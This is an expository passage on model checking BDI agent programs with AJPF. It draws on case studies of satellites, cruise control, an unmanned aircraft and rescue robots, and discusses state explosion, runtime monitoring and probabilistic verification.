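Control engineers had their own method, the hybrid automaton. It has named states, as a finite state machine does, but quantities such as speed and position keep changing while the system stays in one state. A cruise control could have one state for accelerating and another for braking. Flow conditions give the equations for the changing quantities, invariant conditions determine when the automaton must leave a state, and jump conditions set the starting values for the next state. A model checker computes the range of values the system can reach in each state and carries that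 range over to the next.

In *Practical Verification*, Dennis and colleagues explain why agent programs are hard to express as hybrid automata. The values reachable in a state depend on the values at entry, so an analyst usually cannot check the decision-making separately from the physics. In the most common type, the linear hybrid automaton, every condition must be a list of linear inequalities that all hold at once, so a check such as "there is no square that I have not searched" becomes a chain of extra states. The automaton also describes the whole system, including its surroundings, so it is not the code that runs on the robot, and no tool existed at the time to compile an agent program into such an automaton.

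Analysts often avoided the problem by replacing the agent's reasoning with a free choice among its possible outcomes. This makes the automaton manageable, but the model checker can report failures that the real agent would have avoided by choosing differently.

Dennis and colleagues instead divided the system in two. Control engineers verify the continuous part with their own methods, and a model checker examines only the agent. The safety requirement for the whole system is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. For the agent, it becomes □B(¬bad), meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

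### How a model checker examines a BDI program

The first model checkers for BDI programs handled a single language, AgentSpeak. They translated each program for Spin or for Java PathFinder, which checks Java programs directly. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argued in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011) that repeating this for every BDI language would be tedious and error-prone. They built a Java toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages, and extended Java PathFinder into Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which can check any agent running on such an interpreter. One of the languages AJPF supports is Gwendolen, which researchers used to write the satellite, car and aircraft agents described below.

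Checking a program with AJPF involves these steps:

1. The programmer writes the agent in a language with exact semantics, which are rules for how each step of the execution cycle changes the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. The interpreter follows these rules.
2. The analyst states a property in temporal logic, with extra operators for beliefs, goals and so on.
3. The analyst writes a small Java program that stands in for the environment and supplies the agent's perceptions, often at random.
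4. AJPF runs the agent. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, it saves the state, follows one possibility, and later returns to follow the others.
5. After each step of the interpreter, AJPF records which of the beliefs, goals and actions in the property currently hold, and looks for a run that violates the property.
6. If it finds one, it reports the run as a counterexample. If it has followed every possibility without finding one, the property holds for every run in that environment.

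The extra operators have exact definitions:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B(f) | f follows from the agent's current beliefs |
| G(f) | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I(f) | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A(f) | the last action to change the environment was f, performed by this agent |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment |

Dennis gives a small example in *Verifying autonomous systems*, a later paper with the same title as the one by Fisher and colleagues. A vehicle's agent has two plans, and its sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither. Suppose the interpreter always uses the first plan whose context condition holds, and the programmer has written the plans in this order:

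```
if B(path):      follow the path
if B(obstacle):  stop
```

The requirement is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop, which is written □(B(obstacle) → ◇A(stop)). The model checker tries all four combinations.

| Sensors report | Path plan first | Obstacle plan first |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no action | no action |
| obstacle only | stops | stops |
| path only | follows the path | follows the path |
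| both | follows the path | stops |

When the path plan comes first, the last row violates the property. The counterexample begins when the sensors report both an obstacle and a path. The agent adds both beliefs, both plans become applicable, and the interpreter selects the path plan. If the obstacle and the path stay in view, the agent makes the same choice every time and never stops. Once the programmer swaps the plans, all four combinations satisfy the property.

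A tester who tried an obstacle and then a path would have passed the faulty version. According to Dennis, mistakes about what to do when several things happen at once are typical of the errors this kind of model checking finds. Four combinations are easy to test by hand, but ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 combinations at each decision and more than a billion sequences over three decisions.

AJPF runs the program itself, so its results do not depend on an analyst's translation of the code, but they do depend on the interpreter. Many BDI languages have both an interpreter built for AJPF and a standard one, which is often faster. The two should follow the same rules but may not, as Daimler's developers found with their own tools. If a developer verifies an agent on one interpreter and deploys it on the other, the results may not hold for the deployed agent.

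### Satellites and cars

The satellite agent in *Practical Verification* is a good test of the method because its developers did not originally write it with verification in mind. The agent flies a satellite to its place in a formation and switches to a second fuel line if a thruster's fuel line breaks. The developers had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on physical models of satellites in a laboratory.

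Model checking still exposed two gaps in the agent's plans. They did not cover a report that a repaired thruster was broken again, or news of a broken thruster that arrived after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. The developers added plans for both cases. Both involve information that changes quickly, and a tester writing scripts can easily miss such cases.

Dennis and colleagues reported the size of each search and how long it took on a laptop. The second column below shows the number of perceptions or messages that could be present or absent each time the agent acted.

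| Property | Yes-or-no inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite takes up its position, if planning and movement work and no thruster fails | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| A satellite takes up its position or believes a thruster is broken, if planning works | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A satellite takes up its position despite failures of one thruster, if planning, movement and repairs work | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
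| The leader believes the satellites have formed a line, if all of them respond | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| After forming a square, the satellites go on to form a line, if all of them respond | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These searches are all small by the standards of ordinary model checking, but some took over an hour. The researchers wanted to verify the third property with failures in all three thrusters. The extra assumptions made the property itself too large to process in a reasonable time, so they allowed only one thruster to fail.

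A proof also covers only the formula that the analyst wrote. Another satellite property was that the leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions at once. The printed formula says that if satellite 1 has the left position, it does not have *both* the middle and the right, so a leader that gave it the left and the middle would satisfy the formula. This may be only a misprint, because the next formula in the paper uses "or" in the corresponding place. If the property given to AJPF contained the same error, the model checker would report success for that leader.

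The cruise-control agent shows how a proof about an agent can build on a proof about physics. Loos and colleagues had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to show that cars that keep a calculated distance do not collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that follows these rules while also trying to reach the speed limit, overtake on the right and return to the left lane. They then proved □(A(accelerate) → B(safe)), which means the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They proved similar properties for changing lanes. The agent's other goals therefore never lead it to break the safety rules, provided the control software calculates "safe" correctly.

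### The unmanned aircraft

The most detailed case study is *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues. Their Gwendolen agent, the Executive, makes the high-level decisions for a simulated aircraft from when it leaves its parking place until it parks at its destination. The Executive repeatedly polls seven subsystems, including the fuel sensor, the route planner and the link to air traffic control. The researchers wrote 23 properties based on the Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about good airmanship. One is that the aircraft taxis only if the Executive believes it has clearance.

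Some requirements lost detail when the researchers turned them into logic. The rules require an aircraft to turn right when another approaches head-on, to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and never to fly dangerously close to another aircraft. The same formula represents all three:

```
□( B(intruder aircraft) → ◇B(flight phase is emergency avoidance) )
```

The formula does not mention turning right. Webster and colleagues consider it adequate because the route planner calculates the turn after the Executive changes the flight phase. The proof therefore shows that the Executive requests an avoidance manoeuvre, but someone still has to verify that the planner produces the correct one.

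The team tested the Executive in a flight simulator before checking it with AJPF. Most of the properties held, but the model checker found a violation of the requirement that the Executive eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. If an old belief remained when a new reading arrived, the Executive would hold two beliefs about its fuel level at once and could approve a route that needed more fuel than it had.

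AJPF reported this violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds. The counterexample ended with the aircraft parked at Sumburgh Airport, still believing it had 200 litres of fuel. The researchers first suspected the landing plans, but these deleted their fuel belief correctly. The Executive requested its fuel level at three points in a flight but deleted the resulting belief at only two. The deletion was missing from a plan for leaving the parking place at the start of the mission. After the researchers added it, AJPF took almost two hours to confirm that the property held, because it then had to search every possibility.

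The simulated flights missed the fault because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. A test with a nearly empty tank might have exposed it, but nobody thought to run one. Simple simulations can be good at reproducing known faults. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study of a robot in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a field test. That result doesn't show whether simulation would find bugs that never appeared in the field, and the fuel fault had not appeared before the model checker found it.

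Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The first version of this property required the Executive to start evasive action whenever its sensor warned that the aircraft might come too close. Checking it could not show that the aircraft stayed 500 feet away, because the environment contained no distances. Webster and colleagues therefore built a second environment with positions, headings and speeds, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. They used AJPF to check that the separation never fell below 500 feet for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre.

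They compared this environment with the flight simulator, using the longest sensor range.

| Model | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Checking environment, instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Checking environment, gradual turns | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The first version let the aircraft change heading instantly. When the researchers added the turn rate they had measured in the simulator, most of the difference disappeared and the property still held. The remaining error overstates safety, because the checking environment kept the aircraft 109 feet further apart than the simulator did. This hardly matters with a closest approach of 929 feet, but it could at a sensor range that left a smaller margin.

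This check covered about a thousand runs of one encounter, all with the same intruder on the same course. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that readers might equate such a check with testing, but argue that it offers more because AJPF compares every step of a run with a formal property. The check is therefore a batch of tests with a very good oracle, and is much weaker evidence than their proofs about the Executive's choices, which cover every combination of inputs the environment can supply.

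### From correct decisions to correct outcomes

A proof about an agent's beliefs leads to a conclusion about the world only with further assumptions. The search-and-rescue robot of Dennis and colleagues works on a grid of nine squares. They used AJPF to show that if the robot never believes it can see a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited all nine. They then derived a stronger result, that the robot will find the person, from this and three assumptions:

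- The robot believes it can see a person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is in that square.
- The person stays still.

The third assumption is easy to overlook, but the proof fails without it, because a person who can walk might always move to a square that the robot has just left. Dennis and colleagues regard it as an advantage of their approach that the assumptions appear in the theorem, where a user can read and question them. In a detailed simulation, they might be buried in the code. But the theorem gives no assurance for the robot that misses a person under rubble, because the first assumption, that the sensors are correct, is false.

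The same approach works for groups. A second robot lifts rubble off anyone the first one finds. Instead of running both together, the researchers checked that the first robot sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the second frees the person when it receives such a message. If messages always arrive, the second robot will eventually believe the person is free. Checking the robots separately avoids having to explore the interleavings of their steps. But it replaces the interaction between them with an assumption that messages arrive, and a faulty network could make that assumption false.

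AJPF cannot express requirements about how long something takes, so a study of vehicle platoons combined it with UppAal, a model checker for systems with clocks. A platoon is a line of vehicles that automatically follow a human-driven leader. The researchers used AJPF to verify that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. They used UppAal to verify that by the time a vehicle receives that agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has increased its distance from the one in front. Together, these results mean that a vehicle joins only when there is space. The UppAal model used a simplified agent, without the code for unexpected events such as an agreement that nobody had requested, so the researchers also had to prove that results about the simplified parts still hold when the full parts run together.

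In a similar attempt for a rescue rover, researchers specified what each component would guarantee and showed that these guarantees implied properties of the whole rover. One guarantee was that the agent always selects the location with the strongest heat signal, whatever the locations are. The model checker AJPF verified this only for particular locations that the researchers had written into the environment, though it plausibly holds for others.

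### State explosion and the choice of environment

Model checking takes so long because the number of states grows very quickly, a problem known as state explosion. If an agent has n yes-or-no inputs that can change each time it acts, there are 2ⁿ combinations at each action and up to 2ⁿᵏ sequences over k actions. The single-lane cruise control has four inputs and so 16 combinations. The version that can change lanes has seven further inputs, which alone have 128 combinations. The model checker saves work when different sequences lead to the same state, because it explores what follows that state only once. This happens less often when the agent remembers more about its past.

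AJPF is also slow to produce each state, because a single step of the agent can require running a lot of Java code. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster used AJPF only to generate the states and passed the result to Spin. For a simple property of the satellite leader, this took 5 minutes 19 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 25 seconds for AJPF alone. For the most complicated property that AJPF alone could handle, it took 8 minutes 37 seconds, compared with 9 minutes 22 seconds. AJPF alone ran out of memory on a still more complicated property, which the combination checked in 9 minutes 13 seconds.

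Spin accounted for at most 23 seconds of these times, so the main benefit would come from generating the states once and reusing them. On these figures, checking all six properties in the experiment would take about ten minutes, whereas AJPF alone needed almost 37 minutes for the first five. Reusing the states makes it faster to check further properties of the same agent, but it helps little with an agent that has many more inputs, because AJPF still has to generate every state.

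Analysts can reduce the number of states by restricting the environment, but they have to decide which situations to leave out. The safest choice is an unrestricted environment, which supplies every combination of inputs in every order. A proof then holds however the world behaves, as long as the list of inputs is complete. However, an unrestricted environment adds states and can cause false alarms. The model checker may report a failure in which the driver presses the brake and the accelerator at once, or an aircraft appears, vanishes and appears again within a second. Some of these alarms deserve attention, because a broken sensor can report things that are physically impossible.

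Even with these unrestricted environments, the satellite study let inputs change only when the agent acted, as if its reasoning took no time. A real agent can receive new information between two steps of its reasoning. For example, the rain can stop just before or just after the go-home agent looks for another plan. The search could miss a fault that depends on this timing.

A restricted environment leaves out situations that the analyst considers impossible. Dennis's later paper tests this on a cruise control, with two assumptions: the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe. These alone rule out 6 of the 16 input combinations. The property tested was roughly that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe again that it is safe or that it is braking.

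| Environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Restricted | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The restriction cut the time by about three-quarters. But drivers sometimes accelerate when it is unsafe, and the second proof does not cover those cases. Luckcuck calls this kind of difference between a design-time model and the real world the "reality gap".

A more detailed environment does not necessarily make the check more thorough. Webster and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports only whether an aircraft is approaching head-on. A model checker that tries both answers covers everything the sensor can report. A detailed model with speeds and positions might never produce a head-on approach, and the part of the agent's program that handles one would then go unchecked. Rules that mention distances still require a detailed model, so Webster and colleagues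 suggest using several environments with different amounts of detail.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in use and reports any event that breaks a stated rule. In the cruise-control work, Dennis and colleagues used one to check the assumptions behind their restricted environment. They wrote the assumptions as a trace expression, a formal description of the allowed sequences of events. They generated both the AJPF environment and the monitor from this expression, so the monitor checked exactly what the proof had assumed.

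To test this, the researchers removed the code that overrode a driver who accelerated unsafely. The altered agent violated the property in the unrestricted environment but satisfied it in the restricted one, where the driver never accelerates unsafely. They then ran it in a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time. The monitor detected the unsafe acceleration and gave a warning.

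*Verifying autonomous systems* lists three possible responses to a warning: record it for later analysis, hand control to a person, or switch to a fail-safe mode. The choice matters because the monitor reacts only after the assumption has failed. By then the car is already accelerating, and the proof no longer guarantees anything about what the car does next. The monitor also uses the same processed sensor data as the agent. If a sensor wrongly reports that the gap is safe, both will classify the driver's acceleration as acceptable.

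### Adding probabilities

A belief-based proof treats a sensor that fails once a year the same as one that fails every minute. An analyst can distinguish them by exporting AJPF's states to Prism, a probabilistic model checker. Dennis and colleagues tried this with an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a possible collision 90% of the time. The agent's decisions are correct, because it takes evasive action whenever it believes a collision is coming. But Prism calculated that the aircraft evades a possible collision with a probability of 90%, because the agent takes no action when the radar misses the other aircraft.

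In a more complicated version, the aircraft also had to deal with air traffic control and with a navigation system that might direct it to land or change heading. The probability of evasive action fell to 30%. Some of the remaining cases may be harmless, since an aircraft that lands instead of evading might also avoid the collision. To find out, an analyst would have to calculate the probability of a collision, using a model that includes the other aircraft's movements.

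The answers also depend on the probabilities the analyst supplies. Dennis and colleagues hoped to get theirs from tests of sensors and actuators. This is practical for a radar that misses one aircraft in ten. For a component that must fail less than once in a billion hours, the limit on testing that Butler and Finelli described also applies to a probabilistic proof. The model must also represent any dependence between failures. If fog makes the radar miss an aircraft once, the next reading is likely to miss it too, and a model that treats the two readings as independent will underestimate the chance that both miss.

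### Whether the methods are ready for industry

In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that formal methods were not yet ready for industrial agent systems. Model-checking run times support their judgment. A satellite agent with eight yes-or-no inputs took well over an hour to check, and its developers had to leave two of the three thrusters out of a stronger property. If each new input doubles the work, even a computer a hundred times as fast can handle only six or seven more inputs in the same time.

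Later work made the methods more useful without removing this limit. Monitors made restricted environments safer to use, and combined proofs let researchers divide a system into parts small enough to check. Luckcuck argued in 2021 that formal methods were effective in many industrial projects and that engineers should use them for autonomous systems alongside testing and simulation. He recommended explicit, logic-based programs such as BDI agents for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, because these are easier to inspect and verify than neural networks. This is a good reason to choose a BDI agent when verification matters, but it does not show that anyone can verify one with a plan library the size of Daimler's.

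In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a design with this advice in mind. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. A BDI agent makes the main decisions and a second component explains them. Both receive all of the system's information. If an inspector asks why the robot cannot go to a certain place, the agent tries out the plan without acting on it and reports what prevents it. The stored beliefs would also help an investigator tell whether a bad decision came from faulty sensing or faulty reasoning, which a proof in AJPF cannot settle.

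Luckcuck and colleagues chose a BDI agent partly because AJPF can check the code the robot will run. However, they had not built the system, and they report no proofs, state counts or run times. Their design could make verification harder if much of the information sent to the agent became beliefs in its context conditions, because the model checker would then have more combinations to search.

The 2026 research gives little reason to revise the 2014 judgement for BDI agents. Baiardi and colleagues were still building a prototype to make simulation tests of BDI systems practical, a more modest aim than proof. Schubert and Höller's results show that verification of tree ensembles has advanced further, but those controllers choose an action from the current state alone. A BDI agent also carries its beliefs, intentions and a record of failed plans from one choice to the next, so a model checker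 has to search their combinations.
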